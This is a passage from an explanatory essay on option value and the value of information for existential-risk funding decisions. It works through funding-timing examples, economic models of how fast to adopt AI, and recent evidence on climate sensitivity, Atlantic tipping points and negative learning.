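If people will know in a decade what the forest is worth, a planner who waits can build the road in the good case and keep the forest in the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 100 = $50 million, and the planner should wait. A planner who works only with averages would value waiting at $10 million, the average benefit of a road that opens a decade late, and would therefore build now. The option value is the $40 million difference between these two values of waiting.

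In general, if B is the later benefit of building rather than preserving, the option value is

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that this can never be negative. After hearing the news, the planner can still do whatever looked best beforehand, so the news cannot make the choice worse on average. The option value is zero if no possible news would change the choice.

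The result does not depend on a dislike of risk. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they care only about the average outcome. Fisher showed that the same formula applies to a company that can postpone building a factory until it knows the price of its product.

The option value is never negative, but the benefits of acting at once may be larger. If the road were worth $60 million in its first decade, the planner should build it now, even though the option value would still be $40 million. Arrow and Fisher did not claim that people should always postpone irreversible actions, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended them against a critic who had confused the option value with the overall advantage of waiting.

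Waiting is useful only if the planner can also learn something in the meantime. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the chance to learn as a third condition for this kind of option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

### Irreversibility on both sides

In the forest example, only building was irreversible, but with existential risk, both spending and waiting can be. A government that waits avoids spending money it can't recover on a danger that turns out to be small, but it may permanently lose a chance to prevent extinction. Because preventing a catastrophe keeps later choices open, an argument for flexibility can support either waiting or spending early.

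Few choices are completely irreversible, though. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, describes reversibility as a matter of degree. A foundation that pays a five-year grant in yearly instalments can stop after the first, and some of the researchers it has trained could move to work on another risk. The harm from delay also varies. A project may become slightly less useful each year, or a funder may miss a treaty negotiation that happens once in a generation.

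A funder can easily count option value and irreversibility twice. Fisher and Hanemann point out that option value is not a separate benefit to add to an analysis that already allows for later decisions. Similarly, if the analysis already includes the chance of a catastrophe during the delay and the reduced effect of late spending, the funder should not give acting early extra weight on the grounds that extinction is irreversible.

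### Holding money until a warning sign appears

This reasoning applies to the government in the two-world example, which estimates the risk at 5.9 percent. The estimate will rise to 20.6 percent if the warning sign appears and fall to 3.3 percent if it does not.

Suppose the government has money that could cut this risk by a fifth if spent now, removing 0.2 × 5.9, or 1.18 percentage points. It could instead spend the money on a different risk and remove 1 percentage point whether or not the sign appears. Or it could hold the money until it knows whether the sign has appeared. By then, some projects will be too late, so the money would cut the first risk by only 15 percent. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each plan removes.

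| Plan | If the sign appears (15%) | If it does not (85%) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend on the first risk now | 4.12 | 0.66 | 1.18 |
| Spend on the other risk now | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hold the money, then spend it on the first risk regardless | 3.09 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Hold the money, then choose | 3.09 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

Holding the money and then choosing is the best plan. If nothing could be learned by waiting, money held back would achieve at most 1 point, by being spent on the other risk. Learning before choosing adds an option value of 0.31 points, which is more than the 0.18 points by which spending now beats spending on the other risk.

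Waiting is better only if the warning sign does not appear, because the government can then use the money elsewhere. If the sign does appear, the government will wish it had spent the money earlier, which would have removed 4.12 points instead of 3.09. Holding the money in reserve can still be worthwhile because the gain, though smaller than this loss, is much more likely.

The result depends on how much less effective the money becomes with delay. If late spending cuts the first risk by a share f, waiting removes (0.15 × f × 20.6) + 0.85 points on average, as long as f is large enough for the first risk to be the better use of the money once the sign appears. This matches the 1.18 points removed by spending now when f is about 10.7 percent. Below that, spending now is better. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the delay reduces the money's effect on the first risk by no more than a little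 under half.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

The example assumes that no catastrophe can happen before the sign. If a tenth of the risk in each world comes before the sign, late spending can't reduce that part, so waiting removes about 1.26 points instead of 1.31. Spending now is better if somewhat more than a quarter of the risk comes before the sign.

The example also assumes that the other risk will still be worth spending on later. If that opportunity disappears, the government will have to spend the money on the first risk whether or not the sign appears. The plan then removes only 0.89 points, as in the third row of the table. The sign is as informative as before, but it has no value because the government can't act on it. If the opportunity only shrinks, waiting remains worthwhile as long as spending on the other risk is worth more than about 0.84 points.

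A less reliable sign also reduces the advantage of waiting. If the sign appeared in 20 percent of low-risk worlds instead of 10, waiting would remove about 1.24 points, only slightly more than spending now.

The government could fund the best projects now and hold the rest of the money. Suppose half of the money could pay for the best projects, which would cut the first risk by 13 percent, and the other half would cut it by a further 7. If late spending still loses a quarter of its effect, this plan removes about 1.35 points, which is more than holding everything and more than the 1.27 points from spending half on each risk now. Partial spending is often best when some projects are clearly better than others or would suffer more from delay.

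### How much to pay for information

In the example, watching for the warning sign costs nothing, but in practice someone has to pay for the telescopes, ocean sensors or tests of AI models. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) proposed a way to calculate the value of such research on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which include disasters that would severely damage civilisation without ending it.

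A cost-benefit test would need a dollar value for preventing a global catastrophe, and Barrett notes that published values run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett's method avoids the problem by comparing how much risk each dollar removes. A funder should be willing to pay for research until the best plan after the research, including the research bill, removes no more risk per dollar than the best plan without it. This gives

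value of research = c₀ × (r₁ / r₀) − c₁.

Here c₀ is the cost of the best plan without research, and r₀ is the risk that plan removes. For the best plan after research, the cost is c₁ and the risk removed is r₁. The funder averages the result over everything the research might find.

Suppose the government's sum is $100 million. The best plan removes 1.18 points without the sign and 1.31 with it, so the sign is worth 100 × (1.31 / 1.18) − 100, or about $11 million. If the same evidence arrived early enough for the money to keep its full effect, it would be worth about $24 million, so a faster measurement can be worth more than twice as much as a slow one even if it is no more accurate.

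Barrett calculated the value of perfect information, which removes all uncertainty about the inputs. Real research can't do this, so the result is an upper limit on what research is worth. With perfect information, the government would know which of the two worlds it is in. That knowledge would be worth about $40 million if it arrived at the same time as the sign, so the sign is worth a little over a quarter of the limit.

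### Asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war

Barrett illustrated the method with three risks and two ways of reducing them. The risks were visible asteroids and comets more than a kilometre across, "dark" comets that reflect too little light for ordinary telescopes to find easily, and nuclear war. Barrett assumed that astronomers had yet to find 15 percent of the visible objects, and put the chance that one of them would hit the Earth at about 1 in 2 million a year. The risk from dark comets could be anywhere from zero to more than 20 times as high. Barrett put the most likely chance of nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 a year and the maximum at 1 in 1,000.

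One measure, tracking and deflecting visible objects, would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years. It would remove 10 to 90 percent of the risk from those objects but do nothing about dark comets or nuclear war. The other, storing a year's food for 7 billion people, would remove 10 to 90 percent of all three risks, because each could cause a catastrophe by ruining harvests. The food would cost $1.8 trillion, at $0.70 a day for each person.

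| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly risk per $1 billion spent on tracking | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 25 million |
| Fall in yearly risk per $1 billion spent on food | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 million |
| Chance that food is the better measure | 80% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Including nuclear war reverses the choice of measure and makes information five times as valuable. If Barrett's inputs are right, an agency responsible only for asteroids would therefore choose the wrong measure and spend too little on research.

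Barrett offers these rough inputs only as an illustration, and later surveys have often lowered estimates of the risk from space. The $400 million figure is also hard to accept. When nuclear war is left out, tracking is almost certainly the better measure, so research would hardly ever change the choice. Barrett's formula can assign research a value even when the best measure stays the same, but under the usual definition research would be worth very little in that case. The $2 billion figure is easier to defend, because there is a 20 percent chance that food is the wrong choice.

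The method also leaves out budget limits and the timing of decisions. A funder can use it to estimate how much information is worth, but not to decide whether to delay other spending until the information arrives. Delay may be unnecessary, since a government can, for example, build up food stocks while it runs an asteroid survey.

A funder considering a monitoring programme should ask which of its decisions the results could change and whether they would arrive in time. If it can't name such a decision, more precise measurements are of scientific interest but don't help it decide how to spend its money. Several governments may be able to use the same measurements, so a programme that costs more than it is worth to any one of them may still be worth funding jointly.

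### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

Some uncertainties shrink as time passes, whatever the funder does (Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning), while others shrink only if somebody tries something (dependent learning).

Their example of dependent learning is oil off the coast of California. Nobody can be sure that a site holds enough oil to be worth extracting until a company drills exploratory wells. Waiting won't reveal this, so the chance to learn is a reason to start drilling. But biologists can study how drilling would affect the environment before any drilling starts, so the company can wait for their results.

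The choice also depends on how much the company must do to learn something useful. If one well reveals nearly everything about a site, the company should drill one and stop to look at the result. If it would have to develop half the site to learn anything, it might by then have done most of the damage it hoped to avoid.

### Why two models of AI adoption disagree

Two economic models of AI differ on how quickly to adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) conclude that adoption should be gradual. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) finds that the chance to learn about harms is generally a reason to adopt faster.

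In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a new technology improves faster than the old one, and every sector of the economy can use it. It may turn out to have harmful uses, and the harm grows as the technology improves. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster that year, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage that would follow.

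In one numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is harmful is 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If it is harmful, the disaster occurs after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent, and after 30 years to about 5 percent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, only about 3 percent of sectors should be using the new one after 20 years, 29 percent after 30, and all of them after about 40.

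If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology can do more damage, and a short delay gives up little compared with its enormous long-term benefits. This result holds only if the damage would exceed the benefits; otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people may recognise many misuses before the technology is widespread. In Gans's main model, people can discover the harm only by using the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

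For example, suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period if everyone uses it, but has a 30 percent chance of also doing damage of 3.5. On average, it loses 0.05 per period, so nobody should adopt it if there is no chance to learn whether it is harmful. The table gives the average total over two periods, ignoring interest, when people adopt the technology fully in the second period unless they have discovered that it is harmful.

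| First period | How people learn | Can they go back? | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone adopts | From use | Yes | 0.65 |
| Everyone adopts | From use | No | −0.10 |
| Half adopt | From use | No | 0.11 |
| Nobody adopts | From a laboratory that detects harm half the time | Either | 0.33 |

If people can stop using a technology after adopting it, everyone should adopt it at once. They risk one bad period but find out for certain whether the technology is safe. If they can't stop, they should adopt it only partly. But if a laboratory could find the harm half the time without anyone using the technology, holding off at first would be better than partial adoption, which also finds the harm half the time.

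The two models therefore differ on whether people can learn about the harm without using the technology. They disagree less when adoption is irreversible. In that case, Gans finds that people who expect the technology to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly if they can learn about it, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. The chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster only for people who would otherwise not have adopted the technology at all.

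The better assumption depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests can detect direct effects but may miss those that appear only when many people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still have broad effects once everyone uses it. For such harms, it is realistic to assume that we learn from use.

Gans's model has a second period in which people can act on what they have learned, but there would be no second period after an extinction. Gans was mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, from which societies can recover. Using a technology can help people learn about an existential risk only if smaller harms of the same kind appear first.

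Years without a disaster are not always a good guide to risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) warn in *Robust Technology Regulation* that when harms are sudden and extreme, developers grow steadily more optimistic as long as no disaster occurs. A developer can become just confident enough to continue at every stage, even though a regulator with the same information would stop.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue for limits on how fast companies may scale up a technology. Their model combines learning from use with learning over time. Some side effects may become visible only after people have used the technology on a large scale for long enough. Slower growth leaves less of the technology in place if bad news arrives, but it delays the benefits if the technology is safe.

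### Grants that show what works

A funder is often unsure whether a kind of project works at all. If nobody else is trying it, the funder can't find out by waiting and has to pay for a trial.

Suppose the foundation has $20 million. An established kind of project removes one unit of risk per million dollars. A new kind has a 30 percent chance of removing two units per million and otherwise removes none, for an average of 0.6 units per million. A foundation that ignored what it could learn about the new kind would spend everything on established projects and remove 20 units.

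The foundation could instead spend $2 million on a pilot that shows whether the new kind of project works, then put the other $18 million into whichever kind is better. This removes 24.6 units of risk on average. The pilot removes 0.8 units fewer than established projects would have, but each later $1 million removes 0.3 units more on average because the foundation knows which kind to choose. The pilot is therefore worth funding if at least $2.7 million of later spending can depend on its result.

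A pilot has to be large enough to answer the question while leaving enough money to act on the answer. If it had to cost $10 million, the plan would remove only 19 units on average, fewer than if the foundation had funded established projects from the start. But if other funders would also act on the result, even an expensive pilot could be worthwhile. If another funder is already running a suitable trial, the foundation can wait for the results and should fund established projects in the meantime.

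Pilots for existential risk have a further limitation, because nobody can observe an extinction that a grant prevented. A foundation can find out whether a new air filter reduces infections in an office building, or whether a test detects faults that researchers deliberately put into an AI model, but it still has to judge how much such a success would lower the risk of extinction. A successful filter pilot may justify spending much more on filters to prevent ordinary disease, while their value against an engineered pandemic remains uncertain.

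Early grants can also reduce the loss from waiting. In the two-world example, the money loses a quarter of its effect on the first risk while the government waits for the sign. Suppose the government could prevent this loss by spending a tenth of the money now on training staff and testing methods. If that tenth also reduces risk in proportion to its size, the whole plan removes about 1.44 points of risk, compared with 1.31 if the government holds all the money.

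## Climate measurements as evidence

Climate change is already killing people and damaging economies, but few researchers expect it to cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. Ord put that risk at 1 in 1,000 over a century. Most of that risk comes from extreme outcomes, such as warming of 6°C or more, so a measurement affects the estimate mainly by changing how likely those outcomes seem.

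Long-run warming depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit and on climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. A standard approximation is

T = S × ln(C/280) / ln 2,

where T is the warming, S is the sensitivity and C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, which was about 280 before industrialisation. At 700 parts per million, a sensitivity of 3°C gives 4.0°C of warming and a sensitivity of 5°C gives 6.6°C.

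The evidence now suggests that a given amount of warming does more harm than previously thought. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, expects several kinds of severe damage to begin at lower temperatures than it did in 2014. A fall in the chance of extreme warming therefore overstates the fall in the chance of extreme harm.

### Climate sensitivity

Researchers estimate climate sensitivity from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming recorded since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Sherwood and colleagues combined all three in a 2020 assessment that informed the IPCC's current range. A summary on the website Skeptical Science gives their likely range as 2.6 to 4.1°C, with a 6 to 18 percent chance of a value above 4.5°C.

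Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, have since lowered the upper end. They studied the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago when the air held roughly as much carbon dioxide as it does now. Recent reconstructions put the Pliocene about 4°C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, up from an earlier estimate of 3°C. More warming from the same carbon dioxide suggests a more sensitive climate, and one reconstruction implied a sensitivity of 4.8°C.

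In a simplified version of the calculation, extra heating of 3.9 watts per square metre warmed the Pliocene by 4.1°C, so the planet lost an extra 0.95 watts per square metre to space for each degree it warmed. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4.0 watts per square metre. If the planet lost the same extra heat per degree today, it would have to warm by 4.2°C to restore the balance.

But carbon dioxide caused only part of the Pliocene's warmth. Smaller ice sheets, different vegetation and a different landscape heated the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic especially strongly, which reduced the low cloud that reflects sunlight. Cooper and colleagues fed the reconstructed ocean temperatures into five atmospheric models and found that a planet warmed by carbon dioxide alone would lose about 0.37 watts more per degree than the Pliocene did. The simplified calculation then gives 4.0/1.32, or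 3.0°C. In their full calculation, the value that best fits the Pliocene evidence falls from 3.7 to 2.7°C.

Cooper and colleagues combine this with the other evidence to estimate a sensitivity of 2.8°C, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 4.0°C. A lognormal curve fitted to those figures gives about a 1.5 percent chance of a value above 4.5°C. The result depends partly on the starting assumptions. When they started by treating every sensitivity from 0 to 20°C as equally likely, the range became 2.3 to 4.6°C, which gives about a 6 percent chance of a value above 4.5°C.

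Suppose that four fifths of a 1 in 1,000 existential risk from climate change came from climate sensitivities above 4.5°C, and that people had given such sensitivities a 10 percent chance. Lowering that chance to 1.5 percent would cut the total risk to about 1 in 3,000, but lowering it to 6 percent would cut the risk only to about 1 in 1,500.

The new range applies only to a world that keeps its ice sheets, a limitation that matters for the extreme cases. Cooper and colleagues warn that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could trigger the same feedbacks that amplified warming in the Pliocene, though over a longer period.

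### How soon the thermometers could settle it

Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, tested how long a government would have to wait to learn the true climate sensitivity from the temperature record. They picked a true value, used a simple climate model to generate the ocean and air temperatures that scientists would observe given that value, and calculated what those scientists would conclude.

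If the true climate sensitivity is low, scientists would know it fairly well by 2100, with a 90 percent range only 1.2°C wide. If it is about 5°C, the range would still be 2.9°C wide. In the least favourable case, scientists would be slightly less certain in 2050 than they are today.

The climate responds to carbon dioxide at two speeds. The air and upper ocean warm within years or decades, while the deep ocean takes centuries. Most of this century's warming comes from the fast response, but high sensitivity appears mainly in the slow response. So the government would get early reassurance if the climate is safe but only a late warning if it is dangerous.

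Warming this century depends more on the fast response, which is easier to learn about. If the true sensitivity is 3°C, thirty more years of data would narrow the 90 percent range for warming by 2100 from 1.6°C wide to about 0.5°C. Planners concerned with this century can therefore expect useful evidence by 2050, but those concerned with later centuries may have to decide without it.

### The recent pace of warming

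In March 2026, the statistician Grant Foster and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf published evidence that warming has sped up. They estimated that the world warmed by 0.2°C per decade from 1970 to 2015 and by 0.35°C per decade from 2015 to 2025 (Paddison, 2026, *Scientists are trying to solve the mystery of whether global warming is speeding up*). At the faster rate, the world would pass 1.5°C of long-term warming before 2030.

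Foster and Rahmstorf took five global temperature records and removed the estimated effects of volcanic eruptions, the solar cycle and El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that recurs every few years. They then used two statistical methods to test whether the remaining trend had steepened. According to SciTechDaily's *The Last 10 Years of Climate Data Reveal Something Alarming* (2026), the trend had steepened in every record, with more than 98 percent certainty.

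Other scientists doubt parts of this. In Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*, Zeke Hausfather of the research group Berkeley Earth objects that the method may not remove natural variation completely. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania told Paddison that there was no evidence of acceleration. Piers Forster of the University of Leeds accepts that the rate is unprecedented but dislikes the word "accelerating" because it suggests that the rate will keep rising. EdexLive's *Global warming has accelerated since 2015, study finds* reports that the adjusted rate ranges from 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade, depending on the record.

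Even if the acceleration is real, it may be weak evidence about extreme outcomes. The 98 percent figure is the level of confidence that the rate has changed, and it doesn't identify the cause. Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist, told Paddison that the study detected what scientists had long predicted. If so, their estimates already accounted for most of the finding, just as AI forecasts already account for an expected milestone.

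The cause of the faster warming matters more than the rate because it affects how long the extra warming will last. Cleaner air is one likely contributor. Sulphur pollution reflects sunlight and offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases, so warming speeds up as governments reduce the pollution, but this effect ends once the pollution is gone. If the extra 0.15°C per decade continued from 2025 to 2100, it would add 1.1°C, but if it stopped in 2035, it would add only 0.15°C.

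The cleaner-air explanation still leaves some cause for concern. If sulphur pollution had offset most of the warming in a sensitive climate, that climate would have warmed about as much by now as a less sensitive one with little sulphur cooling. If temperatures jump as sulphur pollution falls, that is evidence for the more sensitive climate.

Headlines about the pace of warming are a poor guide to existential risk. McLendon (2026), in *Global Warming Has Nearly Doubled in Speed Since 2010, Major Report Finds*, quotes the ecologist William Ripple as calling rapid destabilisation "a diagnosis rather than a warning for the future". That may fairly describe the damage under way, but a doubled rate of warming does not double the chance of an existential catastrophe.

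### Earth's energy imbalance

Researchers who use recent warming to make forecasts usually estimate the transient climate response. This is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year, which takes about 70 years. It is lower than climate sensitivity because the deep ocean is still warming at that point.

Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, compared 31 climate models. Models that simulate faster warming since 1975 also tend to have a higher transient response, so they drew a line through the 31 results and read off the value that matches measured warming. They estimate a transient response of 1.81°C, with a 90 percent range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. Adding the years 2020 to 2024, which include the two hottest on record, raised the estimate only slightly, and corrections to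 an older temperature record had made a bigger difference.

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, used a similar method but got 1.9 to 2.6°C. They argue that natural variation has held warming down. The eastern Pacific has cooled in recent decades, although most models projected that it would warm, and a cool eastern Pacific lowers temperatures worldwide. If this cooling was a temporary fluctuation, future warming will be greater than past warming suggests. Gyuleva and colleagues therefore filtered out the estimated effect of this variation.

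They also used satellite measurements of Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. Mauritsen and colleagues found in 2025 that the imbalance is growing twice as fast as climate models projected. In *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, the climate scientist Gunnar Myhre suggests that the trend could help rule out models with low sensitivity.

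Absorbed sunlight and radiated heat, taken separately, distinguish between climate models better than the total imbalance does. In a model with a strong response, ice and cloud shrink quickly, so the planet absorbs more sunlight. It also warms faster and radiates more heat. Because these changes partly cancel, models can agree on the total imbalance but disagree about future warming. The split measured by satellites is closer to that of the models with stronger warming.

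The two groups disagree widely at the upper end. If both groups' ranges describe bell curves, the chance of a transient response above 2.4°C is about 3 percent on Boardman and colleagues' estimate and 24 percent on Gyuleva and colleagues'. An adviser who trusted both estimates equally would put the chance at 14 percent, almost three times the 5 percent that the IPCC's range implies.

Gyuleva and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with the lower climate sensitivity estimated from the Pliocene. In the IPCC's central estimates, the transient response is about three fifths of the long-run sensitivity. The middle of Gyuleva and colleagues' range, 2.25°C, is four fifths of Cooper and colleagues' 2.8°C. Either the deep ocean delays much less warming than most scientists think, or at least one of the estimates is wrong. The satellite series begins only in 2001, and the correction for the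 Pacific assumes that natural variation explains part of its cooling. If the models are wrong about the Pacific for some other reason, comparing them with past warming may not be a valid way to estimate future warming. For now, an adviser should not remove most of the extreme tail because of the Pliocene result.

### Signs that the Atlantic circulation is near a tipping point

Part of the danger comes from sudden changes, which a single figure for climate sensitivity does not capture. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a different state and does not easily return. The best-known candidate is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Its collapse would chill north-western Europe, move tropical rain belts and damage harvests. Most of humanity would survive this, so it would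 add to existential risk mainly by making famine and war more likely.

Scientists look for early warnings in how quickly the circulation recovers from small disturbances. A system close to tipping recovers more slowly, so each year resembles the last more closely and the swings grow larger. In the simplest model, each year's departure from normal equals φ times the previous year's, plus random noise with variance σ². The variance of the departures is σ²/(1 − φ²), which roughly quadruples if φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

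Measuring φ is difficult. Instruments moored across the Atlantic have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. With twenty yearly values and a true φ of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, so a rise to 0.8 could easily go unnoticed.

In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 as a stand-in for the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range of 2025 to 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the method cannot support such a forecast. When they varied its assumptions and the temperature data, the predicted date ranged from 2050 to 8065. Old ship measurements are a particular problem because changes in how and where sailors took them can look like signs of an approaching tipping point.

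In 2025, Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse warming or a flood of fresh water. The Atlantic overturning circulation weakened but did not collapse entirely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. In the same year, Drijfhout and colleagues examined runs from a smaller set of models that extended beyond 2100. The northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70 percent of runs with high emissions, 37 percent with intermediate emissions and 25 percent with low emissions.

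These results conflict less than they appear to. A full collapse before 2100 seems unlikely in the models, but emissions in this century could make a later shutdown of the northern part unavoidable. The statistical warning signs should change this assessment only a little. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the circulation is approaching a threshold. If the signs had a 60 percent chance of appearing in that case and a 40 percent chance otherwise, seeing them would raise the estimate only to about 14 percent.

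### When new evidence leads away from the truth

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster showed in *Negative Learning* (2008) that more research can move scientists' beliefs steadily further from the right answer for years. They call this negative learning.

Their examples include the ozone layer. In 1979, American scientists predicted that industrial chemicals would eventually destroy about 16 percent of it. As they refined their models, the prediction fell to between 2 and 4 percent by 1984. A year later, British researchers reported a huge seasonal hole over Antarctica. The models had left out the most important process, chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, so each improvement had made scientists more confident in an incomplete picture.

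Negative learning is compatible with conservation of expected evidence, because people can follow that rule and still have left something out of their model. It also differs from growing uncertainty. A wider range of estimates can be an improvement if the old one was too narrow, whereas in negative learning the range may shrink around the wrong value.

In recent research on the Pliocene, better temperature reconstructions first pushed estimates of climate sensitivity towards 5°C, and the estimates came back down only after a study of where the warming had occurred. If the true value is near 2.8°C, more accurate data led scientists to overestimate sensitivity for several years. If Gyuleva and colleagues are right about the Pacific, the temperature record led scientists to underestimate it.

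An adviser can guard against this by keeping some weight on the older, wider estimate, in case the new analysis has missed something. Suppose the new analysis gives a 1.5 percent chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C and the old one gave 10 percent. With 90 percent of the weight on the new analysis and 10 percent on the old one, the chance is about 2.4 percent, and over two fifths of that comes from the old estimate. A budget based only on the latest paper would have risen and fallen each time the Pliocene research changed the estimate.

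### Liski and Salanié's model of a hidden threshold

We may already have crossed some climate thresholds. If the Greenland ice sheet has passed the point where its melting is inevitable, it could be decades before anyone can tell. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) work out how a planner should act under this kind of uncertainty.

In one economic model, a stock such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere triggers a catastrophe when it passes an unknown level. The catastrophe arrives after a delay of unknown length, and the planner sees only its arrival, so the planner cannot tell beforehand whether past emissions have already triggered it. Earlier models avoided this problem by making one of two extreme assumptions. Some treated the catastrophe as certain to happen eventually. Others assumed that it would strike as soon as the stock passed the threshold, so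 if it had not happened yet, the planner could be sure that past emissions had not triggered it.

Liski and Salanié define the legacy of the past as the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet happened. Suppose emissions rose once and then stopped, with a probability F of having crossed the threshold. If the chance of arrival after triggering is a constant α per year, the legacy after t quiet years is

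Fe^(−αt) / (Fe^(−αt) + 1 − F).

The table shows the result when F is 20 percent.

| Years without a catastrophe | Legacy if the delay averages 50 years | Legacy if the delay averages 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 25 | 13.2% | 19.2% |
| 50 | 8.4% | 18.4% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 17.0% |

The legacy falls as time passes without a catastrophe, because one that was already on its way would probably have arrived by now. Fifty calm years lower it substantially for an ocean current that would fail within decades, but hardly at all for an ice sheet, which changes more slowly. Recent emissions add more to the legacy than old ones, because a catastrophe they triggered has had less time to appear. If emissions continue, the legacy may therefore rise even though no catastrophe has occurred.

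A higher legacy can justify either more caution or less, depending on two hypothetical targets for the stock. The first is the level a planner should aim for if the catastrophe were certainly on its way, and the second is the level at which the planner should stop adding to the stock if nothing had been triggered yet. The first target is lower than the second when a smaller stock would make the catastrophe much less harmful, and a higher legacy then calls for more caution. When the first target is higher, cutting back would achieve little, and a higher legacy makes the planner less careful. Liski and Salanié call this response fatalism.

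In a simplified version of their carbon budget example, a tonne of emissions brings a benefit of 1, the delay averages 50 years and the planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year. On average, harm from the catastrophe then counts half as much as harm today.

If each tonne would add 12 to the harm when the catastrophe strikes, it counts as a harm of 6 when the catastrophe is certainly coming and 1.2 when the legacy is 20 percent, which is more than the tonne's benefit. A planner whose past emissions exceed the no-trigger target should therefore reduce the stock by removing more carbon than people emit. As quiet years pass and the legacy falls, the planner can let the stock return to its old peak, but never beyond it. If the legacy were 10 percent instead, the harm would be only 0.6, and the planner should hold the stock steady.

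If each tonne would add only 1.5 to the harm, the loss from emitting it is at most 0.75, even when the catastrophe is certain. The planner should then keep emitting for a time, and for longer if the legacy is higher. Above a critical legacy, the optimal policy in the model is to emit without limit, which is certain to trigger the catastrophe if it has not been triggered already.

When the possible loss is as great as extinction, fatalism makes sense only if the planner is almost certain that it is too late. Nobody can soften extinction once it is unavoidable, but the planner also has to consider the chance that nothing has been triggered yet. The planner therefore multiplies the expected loss from triggering the catastrophe now by one minus the legacy. If that loss is 100 times the benefit of another tonne, a legacy of 50 percent still leaves it 50 times as large, before discounting.

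The model also leaves out one reason for caution, which is that a cooler climate might delay the melting of an ice sheet by centuries. In the model, a smaller stock can reduce the harm when the catastrophe comes but cannot slow its arrival. The model also gives no estimate of the legacy for any real threshold. Liski and Salanié suggest that larger climate models could supply one, which would be more useful for policy than a forecast of the year an ocean current will collapse.

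### What better observation is worth

A climate measurement is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Kousky and Cooke (2012) add in *The Value of Information in a Risk Management Approach to Climate Change* that the available policies must perform very differently in different circumstances, and that current beliefs must lead to a poor choice.

In one example, climate sensitivity is either 1.5 or 5°C, with a 66 percent chance of the lower value. A government can do nothing, cut emissions moderately or cut them as far as possible. On these odds, moderate cuts are best. A study with an 80 percent chance of a reassuring result would raise the probability of the lower value to 75 percent if the result were reassuring, and the government would then do nothing. An alarming result would lower the probability to 30 percent, but the government would still choose moderate cuts. The study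 therefore has only a small value, all of it from the money saved after a reassuring result.

Kousky and Cooke would rather have governments limit the chance of disaster, as European regulators do when they require insurers to keep the chance of insolvency to about 1 in 200. Measurements would then have a different use, which is to show which policies meet the limit. In their illustrative model, the limit is a 5 percent chance of exceeding 3°C of warming. Evidence of a lower climate sensitivity allows a cheaper policy to meet it and raises expected economic output by about 16 percent. Evidence of a higher sensitivity would show that a policy people had thought safe fails to meet the limit.

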